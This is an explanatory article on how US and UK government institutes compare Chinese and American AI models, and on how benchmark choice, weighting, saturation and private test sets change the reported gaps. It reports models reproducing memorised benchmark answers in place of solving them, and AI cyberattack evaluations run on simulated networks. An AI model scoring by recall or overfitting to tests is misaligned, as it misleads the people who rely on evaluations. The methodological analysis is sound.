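# Interpreting government comparisons of AI models: benchmark choice, test settings and comparability

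## Government comparisons of AI models and how they are made

In a government comparison of AI models, a state body tests several models under stated conditions and publishes the results, with a ranking or an estimate of how far one model trails another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produce most of these comparisons. They mostly compare recent Chinese models with American ones. The result tends to reach the public as a single line, such as how many months a model is behind "the frontier", meaning the most capable models of the day.

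The reported gap between AI models depends heavily on how the evaluators set up the test. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that CAISI tested in April 2026, looked about two months behind the best American models on the tests its developer chose to report. CAISI (2026), using its own set of tests, put it about eight months behind. Both figures could be honest, since each follows from a particular choice of tasks, settings and arithmetic.

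### The two institutes and their mandates

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. President Trump has since signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (*'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) covers its effects at NASA), and the office is now called CAISSI. It published all its model comparisons under the name CAISI.

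The office's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its current mandate. The office makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses "U.S. and adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition, and it looks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models. It also represents US interests abroad and works to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", so this small office has a stake in the competition it assesses.

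The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed CAISI to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted this instruction in a letter to Lutnick. The instruction does not mention ranking models by ability. The basis for those rankings is CAISI's wider list of tasks, which includes assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems. CAISI included censorship results in its two comparisons of 2025 but not in its reports of May and July 2026. Khanna asked the department whether CAISI would test for propaganda and censorship in future.

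AISI, a directorate of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it researches the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. Its interest in the gap between models is mainly defensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) treats the gap as preparation time, the months in which defenders can use the best available models before similar hacking ability spreads to models without the same safeguards. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

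These purposes lead to different kinds of report. An office that tracks international competition wants a broad ranking with a trend line for each country. An office that wants to warn defenders can leave out mathematics and concentrate on cyberattacks.

### The basic vocabulary

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In SWE-Bench Verified, models have to fix real faults in public software projects. The *prompt* is the text a model receives, made up of the task and any instructions about how to answer. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Developers bill by the token, and evaluators use tokens to limit how much work a model may do on a task.

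Many benchmarks require a model to take actions as well as answer questions. For these, evaluators run the model in a *scaffold* (or harness), software that gives the model tools such as a command line, returns the results to it and repeats the cycle until the model finishes or runs out of budget. A model working this way is called an *agent*. *Elicitation* means using prompts, the scaffold, settings and computation to get a model to show its full ability. Elicitation matters because a capable model with a poor setup can score the same as a weak model.

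The other distinction is between *open-weight* and *closed* models. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. People can use a closed model only through services that its developer runs or licenses. The Chinese models in the government comparisons come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models) and Z.ai (the GLM models), and all are open-weight. Nearly all the American models they are compared with are closed.

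### One evaluation from start to finish

CAISI began its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by choosing nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public. CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so the results could not influence the selection. This did not make the suite neutral, because someone still had to decide that those five fields represent general ability.

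Evaluators then need access to the models. This is simple with an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI ran on cloud servers under its own control. Testing closed models requires more cooperation. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the evaluators reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. For the capability tests, they used versions unavailable to the public, which lacked system-level safeguards, the filters and monitors that a developer runs around a model. Institutes cannot count on such cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports in September that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test. Timing can also limit testing. When UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out, Moonshot had not yet released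 the weights, and the institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way the model was hosted.

CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every task) and the maximum amount of reasoning. For agent tasks, it used the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. Each model could use up to one million weighted tokens per task in two benchmarks and 500,000 in a third. In this weighted count, each token a model writes counts as one and each token it reads counts as less than one.

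CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's self-reported score on GPQA-Diamond to catch errors in its own setup. This is a sensible check that the model is running properly, but it cannot show whether the scaffold suits the model, because answering multiple-choice questions does not involve a scaffold.

For most of the nine benchmarks, the score is the percentage of tasks that the model solved. But CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks, and on the abstract-reasoning benchmark it averaged scores differently from the benchmark's owners. A model's score can also differ between reports. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI's July report listed a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The joint report with AISI, about two weeks later, listed 24% for the same model and did not explain the difference.

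CAISI then combined the scores using a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. CAISI weighted the five fields equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260.

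In the final step, CAISI wrote the headline finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier "by about 8 months", because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. That single figure doesn't show the near-equality in mathematics or the wide gap in one of the software tests.

### The published comparisons

The series began in September 2025 with a report that NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The report evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and covered cost, security, censorship and adoption as well as ability. That December, CAISI repeated much of the evaluation for Kimi K2 Thinking, but warned that the new censorship scores were not directly comparable with the old ones because it had added questions. The 2026 reports are narrower, and several cover only cyberattack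 ability.

Institutes in three countries have published further comparisons since August 2026. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quote its main finding in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, their own study of the model for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, published an evaluation of how well GLM-5.3 develops attack code. It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In December the UK's AISI published a test of Moonshot's next model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

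| Date | Source | Models under test | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | NIST | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | They lag behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Most capable Chinese model at its release, still behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the frontier |
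| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; similar overall to GPT-5.2 of December 2025 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber ability |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | Significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber ability, above GLM-5.2 (preliminary) |
| September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues, quoting CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |
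| October 2026 | 日本時事新聞, on Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | More than twice the previous model's ability to develop attack code |
| December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5 of June 2026 on three new cyber ranges |

"Behind" means different things in different rows. CAISI draws separate trend lines for American and Chinese models, while AISI compares open models with closed ones. Because the Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, the comparisons do little to distinguish a national lead from a lead of closed models over open ones.

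The choice of reference model also affects what a comparison shows. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step, and noted that neither model completed its hardest range. A few days earlier, Kovacs (2026) had reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult range AISI had built. As AISI pointed out, matching Mythos 5 meant matching the best closed models of June.

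Press coverage leaves out still more. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, led with Kimi K3's overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for unnamed top American models. The institutes based their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and called the results preliminary. They also reported that in one of ten attempts the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Readers worried about misuse would probably want to know about that attempt before the average score.

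### Two questions a reader may bring

Readers of these reports may want to know which model is better under equal conditions, with the same tasks, tools and budget, or what each model can do at its best, after someone who knows it well has tuned the whole setup. A business choosing a model for an existing product mostly wants the comparison under equal conditions. A security agency that wants to know what an attacker could get a downloaded model to do is interested in its best performance, since attackers have no reason to keep to a standard scaffold or a token limit.

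Comparing two models under equal conditions can give a different result from comparing the most each can do, because a shared scaffold may suit one of them better. CAISI held scaffolds and weighted token budgets constant in its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation to make the scores comparable, which fits the first kind of comparison. AISI acknowledged that it did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the most they can do.

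In practice the reports mix the two aims. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used one agent and one set of budgets for all models, but it also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure "maximal capabilities", and it ran the mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that raised the scores. There are decent reasons for each decision, but the resulting scores don't compare the models on strictly equal terms or show everything each model could do. As a guide to what an attacker might achieve with an open-weight model, such a score is best read as a minimum.

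### Politics and method

NIST announced the September 2025 report with a statement from Lutnick: "The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluators were much more careful. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, CAISI called its results preliminary, wrote that including a model was not a claim that it was superior "on any specific task or in general", and said that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

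The scores support part of what Lutnick said. In the figures CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40.0% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. "Trailing far behind" is a fair description of that gap, but not of the gap on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, where V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%. Benchmark scores cannot settle whether relying on foreign AI is shortsighted, because that is a judgement about policy.

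In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford builds models that don't refuse requests and openly acknowledges having a stake in the matter. Hartford argued that the government wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models and protect American companies, citing the Action Plan and Lutnick's statement as evidence. Hartford also criticized the method, saying that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce, left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, included no early American models as a baseline, and tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias.

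The complaint about motive has some basis, given the Commerce Secretary's own words and CAISI's mandate. It justifies checking the figures but doesn't show that any of them is wrong. The complaints about method vary in strength. CAISI did include an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the comparison was not purely with closed systems. But one such model is too few to rule out Hartford's suggestion that weak safeguards have more to do with openness and small safety budgets than with nationality. The complaint about bias is fair, because CAISI scored every model against the narratives of only one government. The objection to private benchmarks is correct about reproducibility but omits their purpose, which is to keep the tasks out of training data.

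CAISI's later findings also fit poorly with a plan to disparage Chinese models. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and in July it said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

Political influence may have more effect on what is published and when. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release and that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. R1 came out in January 2025, and the first published comparison came out in late September. By contrast, the GLM-5.2 assessment was ready on 8 July 2026 and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared a week after the model did. Publication then slowed. In November the Associated Press reported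 that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. "Stopped" is too strong, since the GLM-5.3 assessment came out in September and CAISI has since issued draft guidance on evaluation methods, but NIST's list of CAISI publications in early December showed no newer comparison of models.

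## How the choice and weighting of benchmarks changes the result

An overall score combines the results of several benchmarks, so it depends on which benchmarks the evaluators include and how much weight they give each one. The effect can be large, as CAISI's separate and combined scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro show. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but scored well below it overall, with 800 points against 999.

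### The nine scores

CAISI weighted its five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. The weights in this table come from applying these rules to the nine benchmarks.

| Field | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
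| Software engineering | PortBench | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |
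| All | CAISI's overall score | | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and FrontierScience has olympiad-style science problems. All three mathematics sets come from advanced high-school competitions.

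V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks, FrontierScience and the three mathematics sets, by one to five points. Some of these leads may be due to chance. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI listed a standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited number of questions) of 3.1 points for V4 Pro's FrontierScience score, which is more than its two-point lead. Only the five-point lead on OTIS-AIME looks clearly larger than chance variation. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2.

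Those three benchmarks also carry half of the total weight. Under CAISI's rule, a benchmark's weight depends on how the benchmarks are sorted into fields. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their field, so each counts three times as much as a mathematics test.

### Reweighting the scores

The averages below are simple averages of the percentages in the table, given for illustration. CAISI instead fits a statistical model to results on individual tasks, and it used 16 benchmarks, including older ones, for its chart of progress over time.

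| Benchmark mix | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 minus V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fields, equal weight | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 | 7.7 |
| Nine benchmarks, equal weight | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 4.8 |
| Four fields, without ARC-AGI-2 | 84.1 | 72.7 | 67.3 | 5.3 |
| Three fields, without CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 88.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 0.6 |
| The same six benchmarks, equal weight | 91.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.7 |

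When the five fields are weighted equally, V4 Pro is 7.7 points behind Opus 4.6. Weighting the nine benchmarks equally instead cuts the gap to 4.8 points, because mathematics then counts for a third of the total rather than a fifth. Without the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst, the gap is 0.6 points. If the remaining six benchmarks also get equal weight, V4 Pro is slightly ahead.

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro in every row, but its lead shrinks from 20 points in the first row to 4 in the last. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects the size of the gap, but not whether V4 Pro trailed the strongest American model in the comparison. The claim that V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 is less well supported.

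Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three checks on whether a higher average amounts to a real lead. The leading model should win on more than 60% of the tests. Its average lead should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across tests. Erasing the lead should require removing more than a fifth of the tests. When Oh applied the checks to ten public leaderboards, the leader failed at least one check in more than half of the comparisons between top models.

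On CAISI's nine benchmarks with equal weights, Opus 4.6 fails the first check against V4 Pro because it wins on five of the nine (56%). It passes the other two checks, since its average lead is about 0.55 standard deviations and the order reverses only when three benchmarks are removed. GPT-5.5 passes all three checks against V4 Pro, with eight wins and a tie.

### Saturated tests

A few benchmarks matter so much partly because others can no longer distinguish between the models. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score close to the highest result anyone has reached and the differences between them are within the margin of error. The mathematics benchmarks were saturated by the spring of 2026, and all the models in CAISI's May table scored between 90% and 100% on them. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so V4 Pro's five-percentage-point lead there is one and a half problems.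 Its one-point lead on PUMaC, which has 55 problems, is about half a problem.

As recently as December 2025, OTIS-AIME still distinguished strong models from weak ones. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, published that month, the seven models in the table scored from 58.3% to 91.9% on the test.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation with an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then calculate the index as exp(−R²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error and close to 0 when the gap is large. To stop very large benchmarks from always looking unsaturated, they calculate the error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which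 they class as high or very high saturation.

For the five models in CAISI's July table, the same formula gives about 0.95 for PUMaC and 0.003 for CTF-Archive-Diamond, which are at opposite ends of the scale.

A saturated test has little influence on the overall gap between two models, even at its full official weight, because each benchmark moves the gap by its weight times the difference in the models' scores. Mathematics has a weight of 20%, and V4 Pro led Opus 4.6 there by an average of 2.7 points, so mathematics narrowed the overall gap by about 0.5 points. ARC-AGI-2 has the same weight and widened the gap by 3.4 points. In the first row of the reweighting table, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 together contribute 7.8 points to the gap, and the other six benchmarks almost exactly cancel each other out.

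Saturation may also mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Equal scores in high-school competition mathematics are a real result, and dropping the mathematics sets would hide the fact that V4 Pro had caught up in this field. But near-perfect scores on such problems don't show which model is better at harder mathematics, so a fifth of CAISI's weight went to a field where its tests could barely detect a difference between models.

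### The dispute over three benchmarks

Two weeks after CAISI's report, Florian Brand argued in the newsletter Interconnects that V4 Pro's low scores on these same three benchmarks explain the large difference in overall score (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*). Brand also had a reservation about each benchmark: CAISI had run only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

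The arithmetic supports Brand's main point. CAISI named these three benchmarks as examples of tests that were missing from DeepSeek's report and on which V4 Pro did worse, so CAISI and Brand agree about where the gap comes from.

The reservations matter less. A bad estimate on CTF-Archive-Diamond could not explain the whole gap, because V4 Pro would have needed about 70% there instead of 32% to match Opus 4.6 in the five-field average, and 70% is almost as high as GPT-5.5's score on that benchmark. CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 figures are hard to compare with the official ones because of how it scored the benchmark, but it used the same kind of average for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro, the only models it scored. Outsiders cannot check the PortBench result because the benchmark is private, but keeping it private also has advantages, which the next section covers.

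The gap comes from three tests, which is also unsurprising because many of the others were close to saturation. Removing those three because V4 Pro did badly on them would be choosing tests by their results. Giving them less weight would be justified only if they measure something unimportant or if the test conditions held V4 Pro back. Brand argues that the scaffolds held it back, which would mainly affect the two benchmarks that use agents.

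As a check, Brand cited an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines a different set of benchmarks using a similar statistical method. On that index, the gap between open and closed models has been roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek R1. CAISI's figure of eight months is just outside that range. Brand thinks the gap in real performance is smaller than the benchmarks indicate, while Nathan Lambert, the newsletter's other writer, thinks it is larger.

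### What a suite fixed in advance can show

CAISI's report already contained two points relevant to this criticism. CAISI had committed to its benchmark suite before seeing the results, and DeepSeek had chosen the benchmarks in its own report.

If evaluators run 20 benchmarks and publish only the nine on which a model looks worst, the result means very little. Committing to a list of benchmarks in advance prevents this. CAISI's report cites no dated list, so readers have to take CAISI's word that it did not select benchmarks this way.

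A benchmark suite fixed in advance can still favour some models in a predictable way, because evaluators often know roughly how a choice will affect the result. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), published on 20 April 2026, eleven days before CAISI published, named ARC-AGI-2 as one of a few unusual benchmarks on which open models were very far behind. It added that "countless random benchmarks" showed them to be unexpectedly strong. Anyone who included ARC-AGI-2 that spring could therefore expect it to widen the gap. There is no evidence that CAISI chose it for that reason, and it is sensible to include a test of unfamiliar problems.

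The commitment also covered only the suite as a whole. In the chart contrasting DeepSeek's benchmarks with CAISI's, CAISI included the tests from its suite on which V4 Pro lagged behind American models but left out those on which it did well. The chart alone therefore gives a worse impression of the model than the full table does.

CAISI's point about developers is fair, because DeepSeek could see its results before deciding what to report and had an obvious interest in looking competitive. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear close behind, but he calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their standing to that alone. A list of benchmarks that an evaluator fixed beforehand is better evidence than one that a seller picked after seeing the scores, but fixing the list beforehand does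 not make it a representative sample of what people use AI for.

Whether a mix of benchmarks is representative depends on what it is supposed to represent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the first of three stages in NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations as defining the objectives and selecting the benchmarks. The V4 Pro evaluation gives a measure of "aggregate capability" across five fields but does not explain why those fields should count equally.

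Defining general ability differently could also widen the gap. Lambert reports that the leading closed developers are moving into accounting, law, healthcare and other specialized work, where training data is harder to get, and expects open models to struggle to keep up there. None of CAISI's five fields covers that work. Lambert says the evidence so far is very limited, so it is unclear which way a more representative mix of benchmarks would move the result.

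### Changes between reports

CAISI's benchmark suite has changed with each of its recent broad comparisons. The May 2026 comparison kept only four of the eight benchmarks in the December 2025 table: SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA, SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME. It left out MMLU-Pro, on which all seven models in the December table had scored between 85.5% and 90.2%.

In its July evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI added ExploitBench as a second cyber test. It also removed ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, without giving a reason. The table still had nine benchmarks, so the change is easy to miss.

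Removing ARC-AGI-2 from the May scores reduces V4 Pro's gap behind Opus 4.6 from 7.7 points to 5.3 and its gap behind GPT-5.5 from 20.0 to 16.8. This counts against the suspicion that CAISI adjusts its suite to make Chinese models look bad. It also means that if the gaps in the July report differ from those in May, part of the difference could come from the change in benchmarks rather than the models. CAISI limits this problem by fitting all 35 models in its chart together, including results on older benchmarks, but ARC-AGI-2 is missing from the July list.

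ExploitBench had its largest effect on the order of two American models. GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive-Diamond, by 70.5% to 65.6%, but lost on ExploitBench, by 57.2% to 40.7%. In a simple average of the four July fields, the two models are practically tied if CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber test, at 83.9 for GPT-5.5 and just under 84.0 for Mythos Preview. With ExploitBench added, Mythos Preview leads by 2.7 points. Both benchmarks measure "cyber" ability, so a reader who saw only the field's name would not know that the top-scoring model differs between them.

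In the preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for the other models drew on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work. They gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error for this reason, but a margin calculated from one benchmark does not show how the model would do on a different kind of test. More reassuring evidence comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which was not part of the estimate. Kimi K3 again did better than GLM-5.2, reaching step 17 on average against step 11, and again fell well short of the best American models, which reached step 28.5.

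### Broad suites and stable rankings

Long before governments began to rank models, researchers had noticed that the choice of benchmarks can change the result. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) used the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a popular benchmark suite, to rank the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first, depending on the set, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another in the top three or top five places.

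One remedy is to use more benchmarks of more kinds, and Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) found good support for it in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which analysed nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, rather than from chance or the particular tests. Each benchmark suits some models better than others, and adding tasks of the same kind does not remove that effect. Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks reduces it, because the differences between benchmarks partly average out. For the same total number of tasks, they projected that reliability would rise from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine.

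Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found that the more the tasks in a suite differ in how they rank the models, the more easily trivial changes alter the overall ranking. One such change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which brings the models' scores on that task closer together but keeps their order the same. This hardly affects the overall ranking if all the tasks rank the models the same way. In a diverse suite, however, the altered task has less influence on the ranking and other tasks have more, much as happened when the mathematics tests became saturated.

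The two findings are compatible. A broad suite is a better guide than a narrow one to how models would rank on other tests, but its ranking also depends more on how the evaluators scale and weight the parts. CAISI's suite was broad enough to show that models ranked differently in mathematics and cyber, so the weights affected the overall ranking.

The choice and weighting of benchmarks matter less when the models are far apart. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that a single common factor accounts for 67.1% of the variation in scores across a large collection of agent benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark therefore tend to do well on the others, and most reasonable mixes of benchmarks will rank two models in the same order if the gap between them is large.

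Small differences in score can reverse when the questions change. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on half of each benchmark's questions, keeping the balance of topics and difficulty but choosing the questions that least favoured any one family of models. The overall rankings barely moved. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one point of each other changed places, compared with 11% to 25% when the halves were chosen at random with the same balance. The 0.6-point gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro on the reduced mix is also less than one point, so it provides almost no evidence of which model is better.

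The model at the top of a close ranking has probably also been lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that chance added 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points to the first-placed model's score across 14 benchmarks. Chance has a larger effect on small tests. In an average with equal weights, the smallest benchmark tends to contribute the most random error, according to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026).

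Instead of averaging percentages, evaluators could count how often each model beats the others, so that a 17-point win counts the same as a one-point win. This would stop a few hard tests from dominating, but adding a model could then change how the existing models rank against each other. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks, in which the first two models tie for the lead. When a fourth model is added, the second model beats it on all nine tasks and the first model beats it on only six, so the second model takes the lead, although the results of the first two have not changed. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show that majority votes can also produce a cycle. When they compared language models on accuracy, speed and length of answer in one logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two measures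 to one. They also identify conditions under which such cycles cannot occur, for example when all the models can be arranged in a line so that results on each measure are best at one point and get worse with distance from it in either direction.

The right weights depend on what the reader needs a model for, so no formula can set them for every reader. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents a tool that lets people select and weight categories of prompts and see how the ranking changes. Readers can do a rough version of this with CAISI's table. V4 Pro is 2.7 points ahead of Opus 4.6 for someone who wants a model for competition mathematics, but 14 points behind for someone worried about hacking.

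## Public and private test questions

In CAISI's May evaluation, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on the two non-public benchmarks and by an average of about 1.5 points on the seven public ones. Some readers take this as a sign that Chinese developers train their models to score highly on well-known tests. Others distrust the non-public results because nobody outside the US government can check them.

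### How public tests lose their value

Developers train models on huge amounts of text and code from the internet. If that material includes a benchmark's questions or answers, the benchmark is *contaminated*, and the model may reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out. Contamination can happen by accident.

Developers can also tune a model to a known test without training it on the test's questions. They might train it on thousands of similar problems, or run the benchmark repeatedly during development and choose the version that scores best. The model then does better on that test than on other work of the same difficulty, which is a form of *overfitting*.

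Keeping a benchmark's tasks private prevents developers from training on them directly. It also makes training towards the test harder, because developers cannot check their progress on it. But anyone who knows what kind of task the benchmark contains can still write similar ones and train on them.

The protection from keeping questions private is also weaker for closed models. Evaluators can keep the questions on their own machines when they run an open-weight model there, but they normally have to send them to an outside service to test a closed model. CAISI gave no details of how the cloud services it used for the OpenAI and Anthropic models handled its questions.

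### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a public benchmark becoming unreliable. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a real bug and the code as it was before the bug was fixed. Tests that the model cannot see then check its solution. But the projects, the bugs and the original fixes are all on the internet.

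OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove bad tasks from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only the task's ID, Gemini reproduced the details of both in one case. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written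 reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

In the other half of the audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was that the tests required a detail that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

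That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, but OpenAI audited only part of it. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Its page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

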